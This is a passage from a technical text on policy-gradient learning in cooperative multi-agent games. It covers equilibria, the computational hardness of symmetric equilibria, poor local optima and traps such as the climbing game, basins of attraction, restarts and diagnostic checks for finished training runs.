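The same function describes a team of three agents that share a policy and are randomly assigned to the three exits. At $c=0$, no agent can gain by changing its policy alone, because the reward is zero unless at least two continue. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium, but it is not a local optimum, because the team earns about $10c^2$ if all three agents raise $c$ slightly above zero. At $c=20/27$, the shared policy is a local optimum, but it is mixed, and the team can earn more if the agents may use different policies. If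 two always continue and one always exits, the one that exits is at the third exit a third of the time, so the team earns $10/3$ on average.

For a single driver, stationary points correspond to equilibria under causal decision theory, where an action's value depends only on what that action causes. A driver who plans always to exit and considers continuing once still expects to exit at the next opportunity, so continuing gains nothing. Under evidential decision theory, the present choice is also evidence of what the driver does at every identical exit. A driver who considers continuing with probability $20/27$ therefore expects to do so each time, which earns 1.83. Always exiting is then not an equilibrium.

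The connection to gradients comes from adding up one-off deviations. For each exit, multiply the probability of reaching it by the expected reward if the driver takes a given action there and follows the plan afterwards. The sum over the exits is

$$3c^2+20c(1-c)\ \text{ for continuing},\qquad 10c^2\ \text{ for exiting}.$$

These are the partial derivatives of the reward with respect to the probabilities of continuing and exiting. Both are zero at $c=0$ and about 5.49 at $c=20/27$. Tewolde and colleagues prove in general that the stationary points are exactly the causal equilibria, provided the agent weights each place it might be in by how often its policy leads there.

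Every local optimum is a causal equilibrium, but some causal equilibria are not local optima. A small change in $c$ applies at every exit, so it includes the chance that the driver continues twice, which makes the reward of 10 possible. At $c=0$ this effect is second order, and a sum of one-off deviations leaves it out.

*Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that every optimal policy is an evidential equilibrium, and every evidential equilibrium is a causal one. A local optimum need not be an evidential equilibrium, because evidential deviations can be large. For example, in the process with positions L, M and R where R gives half as much reward as L, always pushing right is a local optimum but not an evidential equilibrium, because always pushing left would double the reward. At a local optimum, an agent that forgets therefore cannot gain by changing a single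 decision, but it may still gain by changing its whole policy.

### How hard symmetric equilibria are to find

In a common-payoff game given as a table of rewards, finding a Nash equilibrium is easy, because the joint action with the highest reward is one. But that joint action often assigns different actions to interchangeable agents, as in the taxi game. A symmetric equilibrium always exists, though it can be much harder to find.

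Computer scientists measure this difficulty with the class CLS, short for continuous local search. It contains search problems that must have solutions because a local search on a continuous, bounded region must stop somewhere. Fearnley, Goldberg, Hollender and Savani proved that CLS consists of exactly the problems in both PPAD, where a fixed-point argument guarantees a solution, and PLS, where a local search over discrete options does. A problem is complete for CLS if it is in CLS and an efficient algorithm for it would yield efficient algorithms for all the others. No such algorithm is known, and certain cryptographic assumptions imply that none exists.

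Tewolde et al. (2025) prove that finding a symmetric equilibrium of a common-payoff game is CLS-complete, even with five agents. Ghosh and Hollender (2024) prove this for two agents in *The Complexity of Symmetric Bimatrix Games with Common Payoffs*. With two agents, the rewards form a symmetric matrix $A$, and a shared policy $x$ earns $F(x)=x^{\top}Ax$. The gradient is $2Ax$, and the $i$th entry of $Ax$ is the expected reward of action $i$ against an agent that follows $x$. A policy is stationary exactly when every action it uses has the highest entry, which is also the condition for a symmetric Nash equilibrium. Ghosh and Hollender then show that finding stationary points of such quadratic functions is CLS-complete.

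The hardness result concerns very high precision. If the permitted gain $\epsilon$ from deviating is not too small compared with the size of the game, gradient ascent finds an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time. However, a method that needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ updates needs 100 times as many for each additional decimal digit of precision. An efficient algorithm in the theorem's sense would need time that grows only polynomially with the number of digits. The result therefore does not prevent a method from reaching a gain of 0.01, but it makes a general method that quickly finds exact equilibria unlikely.

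Tewolde and colleagues conclude that gradient descent is the most efficient general method for this problem, apart from polynomial speed-ups and barring a breakthrough in complexity theory. Completeness by itself shows only that the problem is as hard as finding a point where gradient descent would stop. Other methods may reach such a point faster, and on a benchmark of 61 problems with forgetful agents, Tewolde and colleagues found some that were often faster by orders of magnitude.

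Finding a symmetric equilibrium is easy when symmetry leaves few distinct choices. Tewolde and colleagues do it in polynomial time, even to high precision, if the number of groups of interchangeable actions stays fixed. This covers a large team of identical agents with two actions each, because a single number describes their shared policy. The hard cases have many actions that no symmetry relates.

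Finding a Nash equilibrium can also be computationally hard when agents do not share a policy. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan, 2026) studies networks in which each agent has two actions, plays a common-payoff game with every neighbour and receives the sum of the rewards. These games have a potential function, but finding an exact Nash equilibrium is CLS-complete. Looking up the best joint action does not help, because the number of joint actions doubles with each added agent and the game's description lists only the payoffs between neighbours.

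Even if we could solve any of these problems instantly, the solution might not be a good policy. For example, $c=0$ is a valid solution for the driver, as is $p=1/3$ in the two-action game. Finding the best shared policy is NP-hard.

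## Judging whether a local optimum is the best joint policy

Noise and random starting points keep learners away from strict saddles, but they do not favour good local optima over bad ones. A proof that the agents reach the best joint policy must therefore separately show that the local optimum they reach is the global one. An argument for this exists for a single agent and for a central controller that chooses every agent's action, but it does not cover agents that randomise independently.

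### One controller compared with two agents

In the two-action game, a central controller maximises $2x_{aa}+x_{bb}$ over the probabilities of the four joint actions. If its current reward is $J$, moving a fraction $t$ of each joint action's probability to (a,a) changes the reward to $J+t(2-J)$. A small change can therefore improve any policy that earns less than 2, so the controller has no local optimum with a reward below 2.

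Independent agents can produce only joint distributions with $x_{aa}x_{bb}=x_{ab}x_{ba}$, which form a curved surface inside the controller's set of policies. At the saddle $(1/3,1/3)$, (a,a) has probability 1/9, (b,b) has 4/9 and each mismatch has 2/9. The controller could increase its expected reward from there by moving probability directly to (a,a), but independent agents can't do this because it leaves the surface. If they raise $p$ and $q$ by small amounts that sum to $t$, they add about $t/3$ to the probability of (a,a) and take about $2t/3$ from that of (b,b). Since the reward for (a,a) is twice that for (b,b), the two effects on expected reward cancel.

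The controller and the agents can start with the same behaviour and end differently. Suppose all learners use softmax policies and exact gradients. They start with $p=q=0.2$, so (a,a) has probability 0.04 and (b,b) has probability 0.64. The agents end at (b,b). The controller's score for (b,b) at first rises 3.5 times as fast as its score for (a,a), but with small enough steps the controller still ends at (a,a).

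### Why a single agent reaches the optimum

A single agent has no other policies to hold fixed, so the agent-wise inequality bounds the distance to the global optimum, not just the gain from a best response. Agarwal and colleagues prove this single-agent form for the direct parameterisation. For the controller in the two-action game, the two sides of the inequality are equal, and both are 4/3 at the joint distribution of the saddle. Projected gradient ascent finds a policy within $\epsilon$ of the optimum after about $64\gamma|S||A|D^2/\big((1-\gamma)^6\epsilon^2\big)$ updates, where $D$ is the distribution mismatch.

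The guarantee depends on $D$, which is infinite if the best policy visits any state where training never starts. Agarwal and colleagues construct a chain of $H+2$ states with four actions, where training always starts at one end and only the other end gives a reward. For $H=900$, their result implies that if a policy chooses the useful action with probability below 1/4 in every state, its gradient and Hessian are below $10^{-107}$, although its value is at least 112 below the optimum. Such a policy passes any practical test for a second-order stationary point, so even for one agent, these tests cannot show that a policy is good unless training covers the states that the best policy visits.

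For softmax policies, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, prove a weaker inequality. In a one-state problem with a unique best action $a^*$,

$$\|\nabla_\theta J\|\;\ge\;\pi_\theta(a^*)\,(J^*-J).$$

The factor $\pi_\theta(a^*)$ cannot be removed. If three actions have rewards of 5, 4 and 4 and the agent chooses them with probabilities 0.002, 0.498 and 0.5, its expected reward is 0.998 below the maximum, but the gradient's norm is at most 0.003.

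When rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the step size is 2/5, the gap to the optimum after $t$ updates is at most $5/(c^2t)$, where $c$ is the lowest probability the policy has given the best action so far. Mei and colleagues prove that $c$ stays above a fixed positive number. If the agent starts by choosing uniformly among $K$ actions, $c$ is at least $1/K$ and the bound becomes $5K^2/t$. They also prove that the method cannot converge faster than $1/t$ in general.

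*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) restates the inequality for problems with many states. The factor is then the lowest probability of the best action across all states, divided by a distribution mismatch and by the square root of the number of states. *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (2026) proves a similar inequality for other parameterisations with a regularised objective. All these bounds concern a single agent. Li and colleagues' chain shows that the bounds do not guarantee fast learning.

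### Why the bound fails for independent agents

At $(1/3,1/3)$ in the two-action game, the gradient is zero but the reward is 4/3 below the optimum, so the bound $J^*-J\le\kappa\|\nabla J\|$ fails for every finite $\kappa$. It also fails for softmax policies, because the gradient with respect to the logits is zero at this point too.

The weaker inequality of Mei and colleagues also fails when applied to the best joint action. That action has probability 1/9 at the saddle, so the inequality would require a gradient of at least 4/27 there, but the gradient at a saddle is zero. Better state coverage cannot fix either bound, because the game has only one state.

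A bound can still hold in a region that the learners never leave. In the two-action game, agents that start with $p$ and $q$ at 1/2 or above only raise them. In that region, the gap to the optimum is at most 2.5 times the largest first-order gain, so every stationary point there is optimal. This factor grows without limit as the region extends towards the saddle. A global convergence theorem for this game must therefore restrict the starting policies or allow some probability of failure.

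### A convergence theorem that assumes the bound

When agents share a reward, they add noise to one another's gradient estimates, so the variance of each estimate grows with the number of agents. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, address this by adding a term that points towards a desirable state of the whole system, such as a balanced load across servers, computed from an engineering model. They prove that when this term and the usual gradient estimate are mixed in the best proportion, the variance does not grow with the number of agents.

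Yang and Liu also state that, for any number of agents, the method comes within $\epsilon$ of the optimum after on the order of $L\kappa^4/\epsilon^3$ updates, where $L$ is the smoothness constant. Their theorem assumes $J^*-J\le\kappa\|\nabla J\|$ for the whole team. To support this assumption, they cite Agarwal and colleagues and Mei and colleagues, whose results are for a single agent.

A game from their own experiments violates the assumption. Each of $N$ agents assigns one unit of demand to one of $N$ resources, and the shared reward is $-\sum_n x_n^2/c_n$, where $x_n$ is the load on resource $n$ and $c_n$ its capacity. With two agents and capacities of 1, the reward is $-4$ if both pick the same resource and $-2$ otherwise. If they pick resource 1 with probabilities $p$ and $q$,

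$$J(p,q)=-4+2(p+q)-4pq.$$

At $(1/2,1/2)$ the gradient is zero and the reward is $-3$, which is 1 below the best. Yang and Liu draw capacities at random between 0.5 and 1.5. With two agents, the game then has such a saddle unless one capacity is exactly three times the other. Writing $u=1/c_1$ and $v=1/c_2$, the gap at the saddle is

$$\frac{(3v-u)(3u-v)}{2(u+v)}.$$

The extra term does not help at the saddle. With equal capacities, the expected deviation from a balanced load is the probability that the agents collide, and its gradient is also zero there.

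This objection does not affect the result on variance, but the theorem does not show that teams reach the optimum in general. The experiments do not show this either, because they compare the method with other controllers and not with the best possible policy. In the cloud scheduling task, the learned policies did worse than a centralised heuristic with ten agents ($-13.19$ against $-12.15$) but better with 1,500 ($-10.41$ against $-10.66$). The method is therefore useful at scale, but its distance from the optimum is unknown.

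### A test for poor local optima

One can refute a claim of global convergence in a common-payoff game by finding a strict Nash equilibrium with a lower reward than the best joint policy. A strict Nash equilibrium is a deterministic joint policy at which any switch by a single agent lowers the reward. It attracts every starting policy in some region of positive volume, so agents with random starting policies have a positive probability of ending there.

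In a game with one state, let $X$ be the sum of the agents' probabilities of playing something other than their equilibrium actions. Near a strict equilibrium, separate deviations lower the expected payoff by an amount of order $X$, while their interaction changes it only by order $X^2$. A strict equilibrium is therefore a local optimum.

The size of the region follows from comparing one agent's actions. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest loss from a switch by a single agent and $R$ the difference between the highest and lowest rewards. With probability at least $1-X$, all the other agents play their equilibrium actions, and agent $i$ then loses at least $\Delta$ by playing anything else. Otherwise it gains at most $R$. Its equilibrium action is therefore better than any other by at least

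$$(1-X)\Delta-XR,$$

which is positive when $X<\Delta/(\Delta+R)$. In that region, a gradient step raises the probability of every agent's equilibrium action, under both direct and softmax parameterisation. $X$ falls with each step, so the agents cannot leave and they converge to the equilibrium.

At $(0,0)$ in the two-action game, $\Delta=1$ and $R=2$, so every start with $p+q<1/3$ leads to the inferior corner. The true region is larger.

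*Gradient play in stochastic games* gives a similar guarantee for games with many states. Within an explicit distance of a strict equilibrium, projected gradient steps with exact gradients reach it after finitely many updates. That distance is very conservative. For $(0,0)$ in the two-action game, it covers only probabilities up to about 0.004. *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria* shows that near a strict equilibrium,

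$$v(\pi)\cdot(\pi-\pi^*)\le-\mu\,\|\pi-\pi^*\|.$$

The right-hand side is proportional to the distance, not its square, so the pull towards the equilibrium does not weaken as the agents approach it. This is why learners with noisy gradients are also likely to stay.

Testing a given joint policy takes little computation. For ten agents with five actions each and one state, the test takes 40 comparisons, although there are nearly ten million joint actions. One can train the agents, test their final joint policy, and search for any joint policy with a higher return.

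Passing the test is less conclusive than failing it, because a pass doesn't rule out traps that are not strict equilibria. The flat local optima in the earlier game where agent 2 joins or stays out are traps of this kind.

### Games in which every local optimum is the best

If each agent contributes separately to the reward, so that $r(a)=\sum_i f_i(a_i)$, the expected reward is

$$J=\sum_i\sum_{a}\pi_i(a)\,f_i(a).$$

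This is jointly linear in the agents' action probabilities, so no agent's gradient depends on what the others do. The problem therefore splits into a separate problem for each agent, and every local optimum is global.

In games with several states, additive rewards ensure that a local optimum is the best joint policy only if the agents also don't affect one another's transitions. The agents do affect one another's transitions in the earlier game with local states A, B and C, where softmax agents can converge to a poor optimum.

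If the reward also contains a joint term of size at most $\kappa$, and each agent's best separate action beats its others by more than $2\kappa$, that action is best whatever the other agents do. The best joint policy is then the only stationary point under direct parameterisation. The two-action game has this property if the team earns an extra 1.5 for each agent that plays a. The payoffs become 5 for (a,a), 1.5 for a mismatch and 1 for (b,b), so an agent at (b,b) gains by switching alone.

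In Yang and Liu's congestion game, all deterministic Nash equilibria are optimal because each additional unit on a resource costs more than the one before it. If no single unit can move to a lower-cost resource, no combination of moves can lower the total cost.

This argument requires units of equal size. Suppose four agents must place jobs of sizes 5, 5, 4 and 4 on two equal servers. Putting the two larger jobs on one server gives loads of 10 and 8 and a cost of $100+64=164$. The best assignment gives loads of 9 and 9 and a cost of 162. Moving any single job from the first assignment raises the cost to at least 194, so the first assignment is a strict equilibrium and a trap. Jobs in the cloud scheduling task also differ in size, so it may contain such traps.

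*Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (2026) gives an example in which two agents each move between states 0 and 1 and benefit when their states match. Matching on 1 is best, but if each agent sees only its own state, always moving to 0 is a stationary point. According to the paper, gradient domination would exclude such points if the policy could depend on both states. This holds for a central controller, but two independent agents can get stuck at a suboptimal stationary point even when both observe the full state, as in the two-action game.

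Changing the objective can also remove suboptimal local optima. Zhang and colleagues prove that a sufficiently large bonus for random behaviour makes the objective concave, but the agents then converge to the optimum of the modified objective, which may differ from the best joint policy under the original one.

### Two games with the same penalty

A poor local optimum does not always catch agents that start by choosing uniformly at random. Two games with three actions and a penalty of 30 illustrate this:

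$$M_1=\begin{pmatrix}10&-30&-30\\-30&5&-30\\-30&-30&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad M_2=\begin{pmatrix}11&-30&0\\-30&7&6\\0&0&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Agent 1 chooses the row, agent 2 chooses the column, and both receive the entry. Call the actions a, b and c in order.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2022) prove in *Towards Global Optimality in Cooperative MARL with the Transformation And Distillation Framework* that in some tasks, multi-agent policy gradient with small enough steps converges to a suboptimal policy from every start in a region of positive volume. They illustrate the theorem with the first matrix, but prove it using a matrix with $1,2,\dots,K$ on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. They expand near each diagonal entry to show that all $K$ are local optima, and $K-1$ of them are suboptimal.

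The proof then shows that if policies vary continuously with their parameters, any parameters that produce one of these joint policies are also a local optimum. A different network architecture therefore cannot remove the traps if it can still represent these policies and the agents still act independently. Ye and colleagues assume that the parameters can represent deterministic policies exactly, which softmax policies with finite scores cannot do. The bound $X<\Delta/(\Delta+R)$ also covers softmax policies. For the equilibrium of $M_1$ with payoff 5, $\Delta=35$ and $R=40$, so the agents are trapped whenever $X$ is below about 0.47.

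Claus and Boutilier (1998) introduced the second matrix, known as the climbing game, in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*. They studied Q-learning, which learns action values instead of adjusting a policy directly, but the game is equally hard for policy gradient. The game's strict equilibria are (a,a), which pays 11, and (b,b), which pays 7. *QSIM* (2026) also describes the outcome that pays 5 as a local optimum, but one agent can raise the reward to 6 by switching to b.

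The table shows what each action earns on average while the other agent chooses uniformly.

| Action | $M_1$, either agent | Climbing game, agent 1 | Climbing game, agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | −16.7 | −6.3 | −6.3 |
| b | −18.3 | −5.7 | −7.7 |
| c | −19.7 | 1.7 | 3.7 |

In $M_1$, all mismatched actions give the same payoff, so the actions with higher diagonal payoffs also have higher average payoffs. Both agents play action $a$ more often, which makes it even better for the other agent, and they end at the best outcome of 10.

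In the climbing game, both agents first move towards c, because it never incurs the penalty. With direct parameterisation and steps of 0.02, agent 2 plays only c after about six updates, while agent 1 plays b about 29 per cent of the time and c the rest. When agent 2 plays c, agent 1 earns 6 from b and 5 from c, so it gradually moves to b. Once agent 1 plays b more than five-sixths of the time, b is also better for agent 2. After about 170 updates, the agents settle on (b,b) and earn 7. The probability of a falls from the first update for both agents, so they never learn how valuable (a,a) is.

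Researchers call this effect relative overgeneralisation. An agent prefers an action that does well on average against its partner's current behaviour, even though another action would do better with a well-coordinated partner. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) relates this effect to a conflict between the equilibrium with the highest payoff and the risk-dominant equilibrium. With two agents, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the losses each agent would suffer by deviating alone.

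Risk dominance does not explain the outcome here. The example in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* has two actions, with payoffs of 0 and $K$ for matching and $-P$ for a mismatch. The products of the players' deviation losses are $P^2$ and $(K+P)^2$, so the better equilibrium is also risk-dominant. In the climbing game, restricted to actions a and b, the products are $41^2$ for (a,a) and $37^2$ for (b,b), so the better equilibrium is again risk-dominant. The agents miss (a,a) because of the third action, which is not part of either equilibrium.

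The same thing happens in games with more states. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests two agents on a grid. The best outcome is for both to go to location 2, but they receive a penalty of 10 if one of them strays to a neighbouring location. Location 4 is safer but gives a smaller reward. Ordinary learning mostly ended at location 4 even though the agents knew the action values exactly, so estimation noise was not the cause.

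Results on such benchmarks depend on the exact rewards. *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies* (2025) reports that in most of its test games, the expected gradient at the start points away from the optimum. Because the paper is about reducing sampling error, it changes the rewards so that the initial gradient favours cooperation. In a foraging task, for example, it cuts the penalty for failed cooperation from 0.1 to 0.015. Success on the modified game does not show that a method solves the original one.

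### The highest potential may not give the highest total

As in the earlier game with the bonus of 5, the maximum of the potential may not have the highest total reward when the agents' rewards differ. The prisoner's dilemma is a more extreme case. Both agents receive 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, it receives 5 and the other receives 0. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities of cooperating. Agent 1's expected reward and its slope are

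$$J_1=1-p+4q-pq,\qquad \frac{\partial J_1}{\partial p}=-1-q,$$

and agent 2's are the same with $p$ and $q$ exchanged. The game has the potential

$$\Phi(p,q)=3-p-q-pq,$$

which is 0 at mutual cooperation, 2 when one agent defects and 3 at mutual defection. The total reward is

$$W(p,q)=2+3(p+q)-2pq,$$

which is 6 at mutual cooperation and 2 at mutual defection.

The potential $\Phi$ has no poor local optimum, and gradient ascent reaches its maximum from every start. But that maximum is mutual defection, the worst joint policy for the total reward $W$. At every joint policy, raising either agent's probability of cooperating increases $W$ but decreases $\Phi$, so each step of gradient ascent on $\Phi$ lowers $W$. Even if both agents start by always cooperating, they reach mutual defection in seven updates with a step size of 0.1.

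A theorem about the global maximum of a potential applies to the best total reward only if the same joint policy maximises both. This is the case in a common-payoff game, where the shared reward is the potential.

### Finding the best policy when information is limited

When agents have private observations, each needs a plan with an action for every observation, so looking up the best joint action in a table of rewards is no longer enough. Two agents with 20 possible observations and three actions each have $3^{40}$, or about $10^{19}$, deterministic joint plans.

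In one game based on graph colouring, a referee privately asks each of two agents to name one of three colours for a vertex. The agents earn 1 for naming the same colour when asked about the same vertex, or different colours when asked about two vertices joined by an edge. They can earn 1 every time if and only if the graph can be coloured with three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. Deciding whether such a colouring exists is NP-complete, so no efficient algorithm can find the best joint policy in all such games unless P = NP.

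The game can also have many traps. Suppose the referee asks both agents about each vertex more often than it asks about all of that vertex's edges combined. An agent that changes its answer for a vertex then loses more from disagreeing with its partner than it can gain on the edges. Every colouring the agents agree on, however poor, is therefore a strict equilibrium that attracts a region of positive volume. With 20 vertices, there are about 3.5 billion such equilibria.

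Tewolde and colleagues (2023) prove that deciding whether an agent with limited memory can reach a given reward is NP-hard. It remains NP-hard even if the agent never faces the same decision twice in one run, has three actions at each decision and finishes after three moves, including moves by chance. They prove this case by reduction from common-payoff teams, since an agent that forgets what it saw between two decisions faces the same problem as two agents with separate observations.

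When an agent uses a single policy repeatedly, as in the absentminded driver problem, even approximating the best policy is hard. Unless NP equals ZPP, no method can always find a policy whose payoff is within a fraction $\epsilon$ of the payoff range from the best payoff, in time polynomial in $1/\epsilon$ and the size of the game. ZPP is the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve without error in polynomial expected time.

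These are worst-case results, so a particular team problem may be easy, but they limit what a general theorem can guarantee. If stochastic policy gradient could reliably find the best joint policy in polynomial time in every common-payoff game with private observations, it would give an efficient randomised algorithm for every problem in NP.

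## Estimating how often training reaches the best joint policy

In a game with several local optima, training reaches the best one from some starting policies and ends up elsewhere from the rest. The chance of reaching the best optimum is therefore the share of starting policies that lie in its basin of attraction. In the two-action game, this share can be calculated exactly.

### Computing a basin

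Under direct parameterisation with very small steps, the sum $p+q$ moves away from 2/3, so it stays on the side where it started. Projection at the edges of the square never moves it across 2/3. Every start with $p+q<2/3$ therefore ends at $(0,0)$. These starts form a triangle of area $\tfrac12(2/3)^2=2/9$, so about 22 per cent of the square leads to the poor optimum.

If the reward for (a,a) is $w\ge1$ instead of 2, the boundary becomes $p+q=2/(w+1)$ and the poor optimum's share becomes $2/(w+1)^2$. This share is 45 per cent at $w=1.1$ and under 2 per cent at $w=10$, so agents fail most often when they lose the least reward by failing. The average loss never exceeds about 11 per cent of the best reward.

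Penalties for mismatches remove this protection. If a mismatch gives a reward of $-30$ and the matches still give 2 and 1, the agents learn as if the matches gave 32 and 31 and a mismatch gave 0. Training then reaches the poor optimum from 48 per cent of starts, even though its reward is still only half of the best.

### How parameterisation moves the boundary

Natural policy gradient and ordinary softmax gradient have the same local optima in this game, but different basins. With small steps, all three methods follow

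$$\dot p=m(p)\,(3q-1),\qquad \dot q=m(q)\,(3p-1),$$

where the factor $m$ is 1 for direct parameterisation, $p(1-p)$ for natural policy gradient and $p^2(1-p)^2$ for the ordinary gradient in logits. Let $H$ be a function whose derivative is $(3p-1)/m(p)$. Then $H(p)$ and $H(q)$ both change at the rate $(3p-1)(3q-1)$, so $H(p)-H(q)$ stays constant during learning. At the saddle it is zero. A start can therefore lead to the saddle only if $H(p)=H(q)$. One solution is the line $p=q$, along which the agents leave the saddle, and the other is the boundary between the basins.

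| Method | Boundary, apart from $p=q$ | Starts that end at $(0,0)$ | Average final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | $p+q=2/3$ | 22.2% | 1.78 |
| Natural gradient | $p(1-p)^2=q(1-q)^2$ | 26.4% | 1.74 |
| Softmax | $H(p)=H(q)$ with $H(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+\frac1p+\frac{2}{1-p}$ | 29.8% | 1.70 |

*Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* (Panageas and Piliouras, 2014) derives the second boundary and the area it bounds for the replicator dynamic. Natural policy gradient follows this dynamic in a one-state game when steps are small.

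The factor $m$ changes how fast one agent moves compared with the other, but not whether an agent raises or lowers its probability, because $m$ is positive inside the square. Suppose the agents start at $p=0.05$ and $q=0.7$. Agent 1 gains by moving towards a and agent 2 gains by moving towards b, so the result depends on their relative speeds. Under direct parameterisation, agent 1 is slightly faster and the agents end at $(1,1)$. Under natural policy gradient, agent 1's small probability slows it down, agent 2 moves more than three times as fast, and they end at $(0,0)$.

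Direct parameterisation does better only in some games. *Beating Price of Anarchy and Gradient Descent without Regret in Potential Games* (Sakos, Leonardos and colleagues, 2024) proves that, in symmetric potential games with two agents and two actions, projected gradient reaches the better equilibrium more often than the replicator dynamic exactly when that equilibrium is also risk-dominant. Here, risk-dominant means that the equilibrium's action is the better reply to a partner choosing at random. In a symmetric common-payoff game of this size, the better equilibrium is always risk-dominant.

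With private rewards, the better equilibrium may have the smaller basin. In the stag hunt, two agents who both hunt stag get 5 each, and two who both hunt hare get 2 each. If only one hunts stag, it gets nothing and the other gets 4. Subtracting 4 from an agent's reward whenever its partner hunts stag doesn't affect either gradient, and it turns the stag hunt into the two-action game with hare in the role of a. Natural policy gradient therefore reaches stag, the better equilibrium, from only 26.4 per cent of starts, and projected gradient reaches it from 22.2 per cent.

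The step size also affects the outcome of training. In the two-action game, projected gradient with a step size of 1 or more moves agents from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$ and back forever, and they earn nothing. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that learn action values in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and remember the previous round. Lowering the rate at which the agents adopt newly learned values did not change the set of equilibria but altered their basins of attraction. The lower rate favoured either cooperation or defection, depending on the differences between action values.

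### What a uniform start hides

The percentages in the table assume that $p$ and $q$ are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Neural network policies usually start with small logits, so $p$ and $q$ both start near 1/2. From there, all three methods reach $(1,1)$ if the gradients are exact. If the starting logits instead come from a very wide normal distribution centred on zero, the share of runs that end at $(0,0)$ approaches 40 per cent under natural policy gradient and 50 per cent under ordinary softmax gradient. The failure rate in the same game can therefore range from 0 to 50 per cent depending on the distribution of starting policies, so a reported success rate means little without that distribution.

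Starting every agent at the uniform policy can also hide how close the boundary is. Suppose $n$ agents earn 2 if all play a, 1 if all play b and nothing otherwise, and all start with the same probability $p$ of playing a. They learn to play a only if

$$p>\frac{1}{1+2^{1/(n-1)}}.$$

The threshold is 1/3 for two agents but about 0.48 for ten. Ten agents that start at 1/2 are still in the good basin, but a few unlucky samples can push them out. The mismatch penalty of 30 has a similar effect on two agents because it moves their saddle to about 0.49.

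In the climbing game, the uniform policy lies outside the basin of attraction of the best joint policy. Every exact-gradient run that starts there ends with a reward of 7, but this consistency is not evidence that 7 is the best reward.

Larger games rarely have a formula for the boundary. One exception is a game in which a central agent plays a two-action coordination game with each of its neighbours. Panageas and Piliouras found that this game has as many conserved quantities as there are neighbours, which is enough to predict where any start will lead. In most games, one has to run the training from many random starts and count how many reach the best joint policy. For $N$ runs and a true share $s$, the standard error of the estimated share is $\sqrt{s(1-s)/N}$, which does not depend on the number of parameters. Measuring a share of 2/9 with a standard error of one percentage point takes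 about 1,700 runs.

### Restarts

If each run succeeds with probability $s$ and the runs are independent, $k$ runs all fail with probability $(1-s)^k$. Keeping this below $\delta$ requires

$$k\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-s)},$$

which is roughly $\ln(1/\delta)/s$ when $s$ is small. The average number of runs up to the first success is $1/s$. In the two-action game with uniform random starts and direct parameterisation, $s=7/9$ and four runs all fail only 0.24 per cent of the time. With $s=0.1$, a 95 per cent chance of at least one success takes 29 runs, and with $s=0.01$ it takes 299.

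Restarts are practical when one run takes little compute and the success probability $s$ does not fall sharply as the team grows. In small games such as those Emmons and colleagues generated with GAMUT, ten runs were usually enough. But in a team of 100 separate pairs, each playing the two-action game with only the total reward visible, a run reaches the best joint policy with probability $(7/9)^{100}$, or about one in 80 billion. A typical run earns about 178 out of 200, and further restarts improve on that only slowly.

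The same team is easy to train if the designer can see each pair's reward. The designer can then keep the best result for each pair and combine pairs from different runs. After six runs, there is a 98.8 per cent probability that all 100 pairs have succeeded at least once. This works because the pairs do not affect one another. In a team whose members all interact, policies from different runs may not work well together.

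Restarts also help only if they vary the factors that determine the outcome. Runs that start from the same pretrained network differ only in sampling noise, so they may all end in the same basin.

When the best reward is unknown, agreement between runs is only limited evidence that they reached the best joint policy. If a better optimum attracts a share $s$ of starts, $N$ independent runs all miss it with probability $(1-s)^N$. So if ten runs agree, a better optimum could still attract up to 26 per cent of starts, at the 95 per cent confidence level. With a hundred runs, this limit falls to about 3 per cent.

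### Checking a finished run

Five checks, ordered from least to most demanding, can help identify why a run stopped below the best reward. The table shows their results for four poor endpoints. The first is a softmax run stalled at $p=0.99$, $q=0.01$. The second and third are the saddle and the poor optimum of the two-action game. The fourth is the three-agent version of that game with every agent playing b.

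| Check | Stalled softmax run | Saddle | Poor optimum, two agents | Poor optimum, three agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest first-order rise | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best gain for one agent | 1.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Largest escape curvature | 0.02 | 3 | none | none |
| Best gain for two agents | 1.97 | 1.33 | 1 | 0 |
| Distance from the best reward | 1.97 | 1.33 | 1 | 1 |

**Gradient size.** A large gradient in an allowed direction means training ended too early. A small gradient in the logits is only weak evidence that training has finished, as the stalled run in the table shows. Dividing the gradient by the action probabilities, or checking the averaged advantages, reveals such a stall.

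**Each agent's best response.** This check holds the other agents' policies fixed and searches for the best policy for the remaining agent. In a one-state game, the search tries each of that agent's actions. With many states, it trains the agent again, preferably from a fresh start because the current policy may be stuck. The search reveals stalled runs and any large change that would help one agent, including when agents that can't see the state are at poor local optima. The gain it finds is a lower bound on the largest possible gain, so finding no gain is less conclusive than finding one.

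A joint policy can be a saddle even when every agent's policy is deterministic and no agent can gain by changing its policy alone. If two agents each earn 1 when both play a and 0 otherwise, neither can gain by leaving (b,b) alone, but both gain if each plays a occasionally. In *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) prove that some well-known worst-case equilibria of congestion games are saddles of this kind. These equilibria determine the standard bounds on inefficiency in these games, but the set of starting points that lead to them has zero volume.

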